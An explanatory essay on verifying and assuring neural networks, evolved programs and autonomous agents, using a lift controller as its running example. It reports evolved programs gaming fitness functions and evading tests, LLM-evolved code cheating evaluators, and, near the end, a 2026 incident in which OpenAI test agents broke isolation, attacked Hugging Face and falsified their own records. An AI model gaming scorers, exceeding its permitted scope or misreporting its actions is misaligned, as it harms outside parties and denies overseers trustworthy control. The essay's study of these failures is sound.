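Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, attempted a complete language model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and dates from 2019. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. They allowed all these numbers to vary by up to *ε* and tried to certify that the most probable next token would stay the same, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. They did this for 50 texts:

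| Largest change *ε* | Certified | No change found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

In the last row, half of the texts are undecided, because the attack didn't change the token but the method couldn't certify that no permitted change would. The permitted changes are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so no certificate covers replacing even one word.

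The certificates are also not strict proofs. To keep the calculation manageable, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the possible error from random samples, then doubled the estimate for safety. They found no wrong certificates, but a rare input could still cause a larger error than estimated. Today's models are far larger and produce long answers, so this work is very far from guaranteeing what a chatbot will say.

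The method may be more useful for checking claims about how a model works. An attention head is a part of a language model that selects which tokens to draw on. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 that respond to repeated names. At the smallest *ε*, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one. An explanation that fits one input may therefore fail for inputs very close to it.

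### Nobody can specify "recognises a pedestrian"

Faster tools would not solve the whole problem, because a proof needs a specification. For a network in a car, the obvious one is "if the image shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'". Proving this would require defining in terms of pixels which images show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within *ε* of it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most work in the field had been on properties of this kind for images, and many of the competition's tasks still are. Local robustness is much weaker than correct recognition, since a network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is robust. The proof also doesn't cover the other photographs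 the car will take. Often it doesn't even cover the same photograph shifted by one pixel, because the shift can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge.

One set of tasks in VNN-COMP concerns camera movements, which are more realistic and can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved that the classification stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the tasks let each pixel vary independently within its range, so some counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce.

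Another approach uses a second network to generate the test images. In one set of tasks, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A tool then tries to prove that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly. This replaces thousands of pixels with five inputs that a person can put limits on. Of 21 tasks, the leading tools proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. But each proof covers only pictures that the generator can make, and nobody has proved that real roads look like them.

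Specifications are much easier to write for control systems whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers. The competition includes small control networks with two to six inputs, and tools must prove or disprove that safety properties hold throughout the permitted input range, not just near one example. Three tools solved all 12 of these tasks, proving the property in six and finding a counterexample in the other six.

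A learned lift controller would be similar. Rule D becomes "whenever the door input is 'open', the motor output is 'off'", whatever the values of the button inputs. If the network were small enough, a tool might well prove this for every combination of inputs, even though nobody could explain the weights. If the building used a camera and a second network to detect open doors, the proof about the controller would still hold. But rule D would also depend on the second network recognising an open door, and nobody can fully specify an open door in pixels either.

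## What can be said in advance about programs bred by selection?

Genetic programming produces a program rather than the long list of weights that comes from training a network. The programmer chooses the building blocks that candidate programs may contain and the fitness function that scores them, and a computer searches for a program with a high score.

### Breeding a formula for the lifts

Suppose hand-written code operates the motors and doors, and the programmer only wants a formula for choosing the next call. The formula gives each waiting call a number. A lift goes to the call with the highest number and ignores any call with a negative one. The building blocks are the distance to the call in floors (*d*), the seconds the passenger has waited (*t*), ordinary numbers, and the signs +, − and ×. The steps below follow the description by Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities,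 challenges and future of genetic algorithms*:

1. The computer creates a population of, say, 50 random formulas.
2. It runs each formula in a simulated building and calculates its fitness, for example from the average wait.
3. It selects parents, favouring the formulas with better scores.
4. Crossover combines parts of two parents. If the parents are *t* − 2 × *d* and 3 × *t* − *d* × *d*, swapping the parts after the minus signs gives *t* − *d* × *d* and 3 × *t* − 2 × *d*.
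5. Mutation makes small random changes, such as replacing a 2 with a 5.
6. The new formulas become the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2 until a score is good enough or a set number of generations has passed.

The programmer can guarantee some things about every formula before she knows which one will win. Every formula finishes its calculation, because the building blocks don't include loops. No formula can break rule D, because none can operate a motor or a door. The building blocks are an alphabet the programmer chose, although Matthias thinks genetic programming takes away even the choice of alphabet that the user of a genetic algorithm has.

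The programmer's choice of building blocks determines how much she can guarantee about the evolved programs. If the blocks included instructions for the motor and doors, a program that started the motor a second before the doors closed would save a second on every journey, and selection would favour it unless the simulation checked for open doors.

### When ignoring passengers improves the score

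Ten calls arrive in the simulated building. Eight come from the lowest three floors, and a controller can answer each of them in 10 seconds. The other two come from the tenth floor and take 60 seconds each. A controller that serves everyone has an average wait of

(8 × 10 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 20 seconds.

Now take the formula 5 − *d*, which gives a negative number to every call more than five floors away. A lift that stays on the lowest floors never goes to the tenth. If the fitness function averages only over the calls that a lift has served, this controller scores

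(8 × 10) / 8 = 10 seconds.

Selection therefore favors the controller that breaks rule S, even though the simulation and the selection procedure work as the programmer wrote them.

She can fix this by counting each unserved call as a wait of *P* seconds. The second controller's average is then (80 + 2*P*) / 10, which is worse than 20 only if *P* is more than 60. With *P* = 300, for example, the average is 68. She could instead count an unserved passenger's wait up to the end of the simulation, but then the simulation has to be long enough. If it stops after 50 seconds, neither controller has reached the tenth floor, and both have an average of 18. Even with a long simulation, she has to add a deadline before she can test rule S.

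### Loopholes that surprised researchers

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 cases in which evolved programs, robots or simulated creatures surprised the people who had set up the experiment. They sorted the cases into four categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, which give high scores to something the researcher didn't want
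- unintended debugging, in which candidates exploit an unknown bug in the software or hardware
- solutions that exceed expectations, which are valid but which the researcher hadn't considered or had thought impossible
- convergence with biology, in which the results resemble something found in nature.

The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures did nearly ten times better, but they weren't jumping either. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high. The scores looked excellent, and Krcah found the problem only by watching the creatures move.

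In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the value for the force overflowed in the simulator, which then sometimes recorded zero force and therefore no strain on the aircraft or pilot. An overflow also destroyed Ariane 5, but in Feldt's experiment selection favoured programs that caused one.

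Another experiment resembles the problem of language models that recognise tests. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms eventually got faster anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but organisms evolved that used their faster method only some of the time. One that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by monitoring the organisms during the experiment itself and deleting any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

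These cases show that a better fitness function may have a loophole of its own, which programmers can't detect from the score alone. We can't use the cases to estimate how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved hardware instead of software. He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by changing the bits in its memory, and restricted evolution to a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any parts outside the chip. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so he could test every candidate circuit on the chip itself.

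With a population of 50, the run took 5,000 generations and two to three weeks. The final circuit seemed to work perfectly. Thompson then held the outputs of cells constant to find which ones the circuit needed, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its output. He suggested that the cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetically, but he didn't establish which.

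Thompson's circuit worked across the whole 10 °C range that had occurred during evolution and became unreliable outside it. He expected trouble on a second chip, but in this paper he only moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit as slightly more fragile, writing that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the lab.

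The fitness function measured how the circuit behaved on one chip at certain temperatures, so the score was good evidence only for those conditions. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would broaden the evidence but still wouldn't cover every chip.

### Most of GenProg's repairs were wrong

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty programs. Its fitness function is essentially the number of tests a candidate passes. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

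GenProg's best-known result was that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined these repairs and those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function return early.

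| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that gave the right output on every test | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The numbers drop sharply between the first two columns because some of the original tests checked only that the program had ended without reporting an error, not that its output was right. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Some patches removed useful features or introduced security holes.

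Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg on real defects with corrected tests and extra ones that exposed the faulty patches, and it produced no patches at all. Lehman and colleagues later gave a more optimistic account than this result supports, in which better fitness functions or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs.

One possible reason is that GenProg's changes could rarely produce a correct repair. A later system's possible changes included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's included correct patches for only three of those. Another possible reason is that the fitness function gave the search almost no guidance. For most defects, the original program failed only one test, so its score was one point below the maximum, and a half-finished repair scored no better than no repair. Thompson had a similar problem. His early experiments measured only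 whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and they failed. He succeeded with a measure that could register very small improvements.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes to a program usually make it worse, so newer systems use a language model to propose the changes. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a population of programs, a language model varies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, acts as the fitness function (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

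These systems have moved beyond toy problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms that AlphaEvolve optimised are running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The company is describing its own product, but it probably wouldn't run its data centres on code that didn't work.

Recent evolved programs exploit the same kinds of loopholes as older ones. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an attempt to evolve a program that balances the load among a language model's "experts", which are parts of the model that each handle some of its input. One program achieved a very even balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. Another was supposed to respect a memory limit, but the limit was undefined, so the program caught the resulting error and continued without one. Such tricks were more frequent and subtler when the model editing the code could rewrite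 the whole file than when it could make only limited edits.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two similar failures. The programs had to decide which stored results a language model should keep when its memory was limited, but the evaluator didn't check that they kept the permitted number. The researchers added the check and retested the programs. In another run, they threw out the program from iteration 1,264 as a second case of cheating and reported the one from iteration 1,073 instead.

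A cheating program also affects later generations, because its high score makes it a likely parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second language-model agent reads each successful candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs can't become parents. This should help with obvious tricks, although the second agent can make mistakes.

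A program can do worse than its score suggests even if it uses no trick. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems that all use language models. On programming contest problems, they ran programs selected for their public scores on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score improved but the private one didn't. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had risen, while another system gained 1,606.

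It is also unclear how much selection contributes to the successes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling (asking a language model for many separate solutions) can often match evolution at a fraction of the cost. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings.

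Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to the 2018 collection, with 26 cases from several areas of machine learning. They argue that today's large models haven't eliminated these failures and can make them worse. The cases in both collections show what can happen, but not how often it does.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the same method to a coding agent. It keeps an archive of earlier versions of the agent and picks some as parents, each of which produces a new version by modifying its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs have turned out to be impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead. The results show how well each version did on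 the tests, but they don't guarantee that a change is an improvement, as a proof would.

The agent couldn't change the procedure that chose the parents and maintained the archive, so its developers kept control of selection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Developers of such a system have to deliberately protect any part they want to keep fixed.

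### Do people actually evolve software?

Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One of his examples is a system whose developers claimed it could create complete programs. It needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans".

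His main explanation is that there are a vast number of possible programs and few gradual paths between them. Evolution works well if a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, but a program with one wrong instruction may not work at all. The GenProg results support this explanation. He also estimated how much computation biological evolution had used, and concluded that computers might never match it.

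AlphaEvolve doesn't refute his claim as he worded it. It doesn't start from scratch, because the user provides a baseline algorithm to improve (Beyer 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The user also has to specify what counts as an improvement, which can take a lot of human work. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to specify (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

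But Yampolskiy's title is now out of date. Google uses evolved code, and since July 2026 all its cloud customers have been able to evolve their own. The progress came from language models trained on human code, which can change several lines together in a way that makes sense, so the search no longer depends on a lucky series of random changes. It didn't require matching the computing power of nature, as his estimates might have suggested.

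### Is evolved code more obscure than a neural network?

Evolved source code seems to belong before neural networks in Matthias's sequence of lost control, though he puts genetic programming after them. Qi and colleagues could see from reading GenProg's patches that nearly all of them just deleted something, while nobody can make a comparable list of what training changed by reading the weights of a large network.

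Evolved code may still take effort to understand. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved set of signal-directing rules that looked too short to work. The researchers suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested the rules on every possible case, and all the results were correct. They examined the code and found that it relied on the order in which the rule engine evaluated the rules, so a reader had to know the engine as well as the rules, as with Prolog. In the mathematical tasks studied by Pelleriti and colleagues, the best program at the end of a run typically had about a third more lines than the first program and 70% more numerical constants. A reader can see what such a constant does but may not be able to tell why it has that value.

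Thompson had the complete wiring diagram of his evolved circuit, but it didn't explain why the unconnected cells mattered. In that respect the circuit was harder to understand than a neural network, whose weights and formula determine its output apart from rounding. People can also evolve a network's weights, and the result is as hard to understand as any other network. How hard an evolved product is to understand therefore depends mostly on what it is made of.

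Another advantage of source code is that a solver can sometimes prove it correct. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014) describes a system that evolves short programs without loops and translates them into logical formulas. The solver Z3 then checks each formula against the specification. If the program is wrong, Z3 can supply a counterexample, an input that gives a wrong result. The fitness function also uses Z3's results. In one experiment, the system took a few seconds to produce a program that was correct for all inputs.

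Krzysztof Krawiec and colleagues developed a related method in 2017, which they called counterexample-driven genetic programming. It adds each counterexample to the tests that later candidates have to pass. Suppose the lift programmer wants a program that returns the smaller of two distances, *a* and *b*. The specification is that the result must equal one of them and exceed neither. A run might go like this:

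| Candidate | Solver's counterexample (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|
| Return *a* | (5, 3) |
| Return *b* | (2, 7) |
| If *a* = 5, return 3; otherwise return 2 | (4, 9) |
| If *a* < *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b* | None exists |

The third candidate passes both tests collected so far, so a fitness function that only counted passed tests would give it full marks. The solver rejects it because a proof has to cover every pair of distances, and the candidate fails on at least one untested pair. If evolution continued while the lifts were in use, the solver could check each new version the same way before that version took control.

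This method can't establish that a controller achieves goal W until somebody writes W as a precise specification. Larger programs and programs with loops are also much harder for a solver to check. Where the method works, the programmer knows before the run starts that any program it accepts will meet the specification, but not what that program will look like or whether the run will find one.

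## What changes when software acts on its own?

Each action a program takes changes the situation in which it chooses the next, so when nobody approves the actions one by one, a mistake can affect later actions before anyone notices it. Matthias puts agents last in his sequence of steps by which programmers lose control, but how much programmers can predict about an agent depends on how it chooses its actions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses among hand-written plans, so researchers have been able to count the things it might do and prove some properties of its choices.

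### How a BDI agent gets home

In a BDI agent, a belief is an entry in the agent's data, such as "it is raining". Each plan in the library consists of the event it is meant for, a condition for using it, and a list of steps. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe the usual cycle:

1. An event occurs, such as the arrival of a new goal.
2. The agent collects the relevant plans, which are the ones meant for that event.
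3. It compares their conditions with its beliefs. The plans whose conditions hold are applicable.
4. It picks an applicable plan and carries out the steps. A step is either an action or a further goal, which starts the same cycle one level down.
5. If a step fails, the plan fails, and the agent returns to step 3 to look for a plan it hasn't tried yet. The goal fails only when no applicable plan is left.

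Their example is an agent that wants to go home and has three plans:

| Plan | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is imminent | Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home |
| B | It isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C | None | Walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home |

Suppose it is raining and a train is due. The agent picks plan A, the train, but walks to the station and finds that the trains are late. The rain rules out plan B, cycling, so the agent tries plan C, the bus. If the bus drivers are on strike and the rain has stopped by then, the agent may cycle home. A person wrote every step, but nobody wrote the sequence A, C, B, which depended on the weather, the trains and the strike.

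A plan may also work or fail depending on what the agent did earlier. An agent that has walked to the station may still own a bicycle, but the bicycle is back at the office. A plan that needs the bicycle would work if the agent tried it first but fail if the agent tried it third. A tester who tried each plan separately would miss the problem.

A plan counts as successful if all its steps succeed, even if the agent behaved incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that successfully turns every light at a junction green.

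### Six trillion ways to succeed

Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths such an agent can take, where a path is one complete sequence of actions, including the ones that fail. They assumed a very regular agent to keep the mathematics manageable. In their smallest example, every goal has two plans. A plan at the lowest level is a single action, and every other plan has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them.

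Without retries, a goal at the lowest level can succeed in 2 ways, one for each plan. A goal one level up also has two plans, and each plan requires two subgoals that can each succeed in 2 ways, so the goal can succeed in 2 × 2<sup>2</sup> = 8 ways. A goal at the next level can succeed in 2 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 128 ways.

With retries, the lowest goal already has 4 successful paths: the first plan works, the second plan works, the first fails and then the second works, or the second fails and then the first works. The extra paths multiply at every level.

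| Levels of goals | Actions in the plan library | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The agent with 62 actions also has about 18 trillion paths on which it fails. A procedural program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and most such programs have far fewer. Among all possible programs with seven statements, for example, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is 4.4.

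Real agents are less regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined one that the car maker Daimler built to manage business processes. It had 57 goals and 294,912 successful paths without retries. With retries, it had between 10<sup>12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how many actions they assumed in each plan. Ten thousand tests of the much smaller agent in the table would cover fewer than two in a billion of its successful paths. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that nobody can gain assurance about a whole BDI system by testing it.

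### Counting branches instead of paths

That conclusion depends on requiring the tests to cover every path, which is a very demanding standard. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the comparison for branch coverage, which only requires the tests to take each branch at least once, in any combination. The agent with 62 actions then needs just 141 tests.

A procedural program of the same size needs at most 62 tests if it has no exception handlers, which are pieces of code that take over when a statement reports an error. If one statement in a hundred is an exception handler, which is realistic, it may need up to 122. The agent is still slightly harder to test, but some larger procedural programs are harder to test than agents of the same size. For example, an agent with 776 actions needs 1,585 tests, while a procedural program of that size with a realistic share of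 exception handlers may need up to 6,940.

Branch coverage can find a plan that never works or a condition written the wrong way round. Winikoff treats it as the minimum for any program. It would probably miss the bicycle left at the office, because that fault appears only after particular earlier steps. Path coverage suits such faults better, but testing every path would never end. The path count is therefore mainly useful for judging whether testing alone can be enough.

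A huge number of paths doesn't rule out a proof, as the short proof of rule D showed.

### Proving what an agent will choose

A model checker checks every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach against a given property. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) use this method on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their tool runs the agent's own program, and whenever a sensor might or might not report something, it follows both possibilities.

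One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They write B for "the agent believes" and check the property

B *can_leave* → (B *found* ∨ B *area_empty*)

The proof shows that, for every combination of sensor reports, the robot believes it can leave only if it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. But the robot may still leave behind a survivor whom its sensors can't detect under rubble, without violating this property. To prove that the robot leaves only when it has found someone or the area really is empty, an engineer has to assume that the sensors work and support that assumption with other evidence.

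Another example is a satellite that should stay on a set path. Nobody can prove that it always will, because a leaking fuel line could push it off. But the researchers could prove that whenever the software's data indicate that the satellite has left the path, the software sets a goal of returning to it. One failed proof also exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once if a new destination arrived while it was correcting its course.

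Fisher and colleagues argue that this is as much as anyone can reasonably promise, because no model of the real world is perfect. They compare the agent to a pilot, whom aircraft certification usually assumes will try to fly safely. With an agent, a model checker can examine whether it will try to act safely. They also think it matters whether a robot causes danger knowingly or by accident.

That difference may matter for blame, but it doesn't help a passenger. A proof that a lift agent never starts the motor while it believes a door is open protects passengers only if the door sensor is right. Fisher and colleagues accept that somebody has to analyse the accuracy of the agent's beliefs separately. Splitting the problem lets engineers prove the part about choices completely and concentrate their physical tests on the sensors.

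### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of the space probe Deep Space 1, about 60 million miles from Earth. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned general goals into a schedule of activities, an executive issued the commands, and a diagnosis program watched for faults and suggested remedies.

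Two years earlier, researchers had used a model checker on part of the executive. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report that they condensed about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model by hand. This took 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about another week. They found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would not have found them.

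One of the errors was in a background task that compared the state of the spacecraft with a table of what other tasks needed. The task checked whether anything had changed and, if not, waited for the next signal. It missed any signal that arrived after the check but before it started waiting. The two-threaded lift controller could also act on an outdated check.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999 and had met 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two threads in the executive were waiting for each other. The bug had exactly the same form as the missed signal of 1997 but was in another part of the code. It had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests because it required very unlikely timing.

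The engineers found the cause that afternoon. That Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario, and the agent met its remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix, but mission managers decided not to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

This was an ordinary threading error in hand-written code. Giving the agent more freedom to choose did not cause it, although an agent that has to respond to many events at once probably needs more threads than a simpler program. A proof that the agent always chose well would not have helped, since a deadlocked executive can't act on its choices.

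The case also weakens Matthias's point that the maker of a program that steers a space vehicle may learn of a failure too late to intervene. The engineers of Remote Agent learned of the failure within hours and diagnosed it the same day. They could have switched the agent off with a single command, because they had planned for that before launch.

### Agents that work alone but fail together

Nicholas Jennings, an early advocate of building software out of agents, warned in 2000 that the outcomes of agents' interactions are inherently unpredictable. Agents that each follow a sensible rule can produce a bad result together. Suppose two lifts each have their own agent, and both agents follow the rule "if the other lift is at least as near to a call, leave the call to it". If the lifts are at floors 3 and 7 and someone calls from floor 5, each agent leaves the call to the other, and the passenger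 waits forever unless something else moves a lift.

A tester who studied either agent alone would find no fault in it. If the programmer changes "at least as near" to "nearer", both lifts go to floor 5. She has to add a rule that treats the agents differently, such as one that sends lift 1 when the distances are equal.

A model checker would find this problem easily with two lifts, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added agent. A lift has 60 possible conditions if we leave out the buttons, so ten lifts have 60<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, combinations.

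NASA faced a larger version of this problem when it considered sending 1,000 small spacecraft to explore the asteroid belt. Most would carry a single instrument, while others would form teams and pass on messages. In *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues surveyed mathematical methods for checking such a swarm. They wanted methods that could handle emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among many members and is not visible in any one of them. Only two of the methods had been used to analyse emergent behaviour in swarms. The researchers rejected simulation for verification because simulated runs can miss a harmful pattern.

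Fisher and colleagues suggest checking each agent separately and then combining the results by proof. In one of their scenarios, a robot searches for survivors and another clears rubble. Proving that the robots cooperate also requires assuming that messages between them arrive. Checking the agents separately avoids multiplying their states, but it only works if the designer knows how the agents can affect each other. The two lift agents, for example, interact without exchanging a message.

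### Agents without a plan library

A language-model agent has no library of plans. At each step the model writes text, and the surrounding software carries out any commands in it. Even the vocabulary of GPT-2, an old model, allows about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens. Nobody has written down when each would be appropriate, so a tester has no tree of goals and plans to count, and a model checker has no explicit list of beliefs to compare with the agent's choices.

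The result of each action comes back to the model as more text, so an error message or a web page can change what the agent does next. A successful test may give a different result when repeated, because a model's output can vary between runs. But the developer writes the software around the model, and engineers can test or verify that part like any other program.

People often estimate the reliability of such agents by multiplying. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

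0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

or 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it is about 90%. The calculation is correct, but its assumption of independence is usually wrong.

Errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. In an extreme case, an agent might fail at every step of one task in a hundred and make no mistakes in the rest. It would get 99% of its steps right on average and also complete 99% of its tasks.

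An agent may also recover from its errors. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how much retries help a BDI agent in which every goal has three plans and every plan above the lowest level has three subgoals. They assumed that each action fails 5% of the time:

| Levels of goals | Chance of failure without retries | Chance of failure with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
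| 4 | 98% | 0.86% |

The retries that add trillions of paths also make the agent far more reliable, so removing them to simplify testing would usually make the agent worse.

These figures also assume that plans fail independently, which understates the risk when failures share a cause. Two plans that each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons will both fail one time in a hundred, but if the failures come from a faulty sensor that both plans rely on, both will fail one time in ten and retrying won't help. The agent may also find that no plan is applicable. When Winikoff and Cranefield added a 5% chance of this each time the agent looks for a plan, the last figure in the table rose from 0.86% to 16.5%.

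A language-model agent can also retry after an error, but only if something alerts it. If it has misread its instructions, it may misread them again when it checks its work. The reliability of each step therefore poorly predicts whether the agent will complete a whole task, so developers have to measure how often it does.

When several language-model agents work together, they can also fail because of how they interact. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures in such systems into 14 types. Some came from poor design or instructions, others from agents working at cross purposes, and others from inadequate checking of the results. A more capable model would not necessarily prevent these failures, since even competent people can fail as a team.

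### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated when they were supposed to work separately, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

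OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well they could exploit known weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work on its own task, fully isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found a way to communicate. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. METR thinks the main purpose was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

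Evolved programs had exploited faulty scoring long before this, but only inside their test environment. OpenAI's agents went on to attack another company.

A false belief also influenced the agents. They had quickly found a way to produce the answers the scorer would accept without solving the tasks, but they didn't rely on it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The programmer of a BDI agent writes its beliefs into a list that a model checker can examine, but nobody had written this belief into such a list.

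Testing agents one at a time would probably not have revealed how the group behaved. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the others, and together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. OpenAI's test relied on the agents being isolated, much as the software in Ariane 5 relied on an old limit on horizontal velocity. When that assumption failed, results from isolated agents no longer predicted what would happen.

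The incident was also harder to reconstruct than the loss of Ariane 5. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents for much of the reading, although it describes such agents as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

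## Can software that keeps learning after release be assured?

If a developer freezes a trained neural network's weights before release, the network will produce the same output for a given input next year as it does today, apart from rounding, so earlier tests and proofs still apply. Other systems keep adjusting their weights or plans while in use, so last month's test results may no longer apply to them.

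Matthias argues that some jobs need software that keeps learning while in use. His example is the lift controller in a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. During a one-week conference on floor 34, the controller should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should unlearn this. Because it learns by trial and error, its maker has to permit errors, which makes them a feature of the system rather than a flaw in the product. Matthias adds that nobody can fully check what such a network has learned, even indirectly, because it keeps changing.

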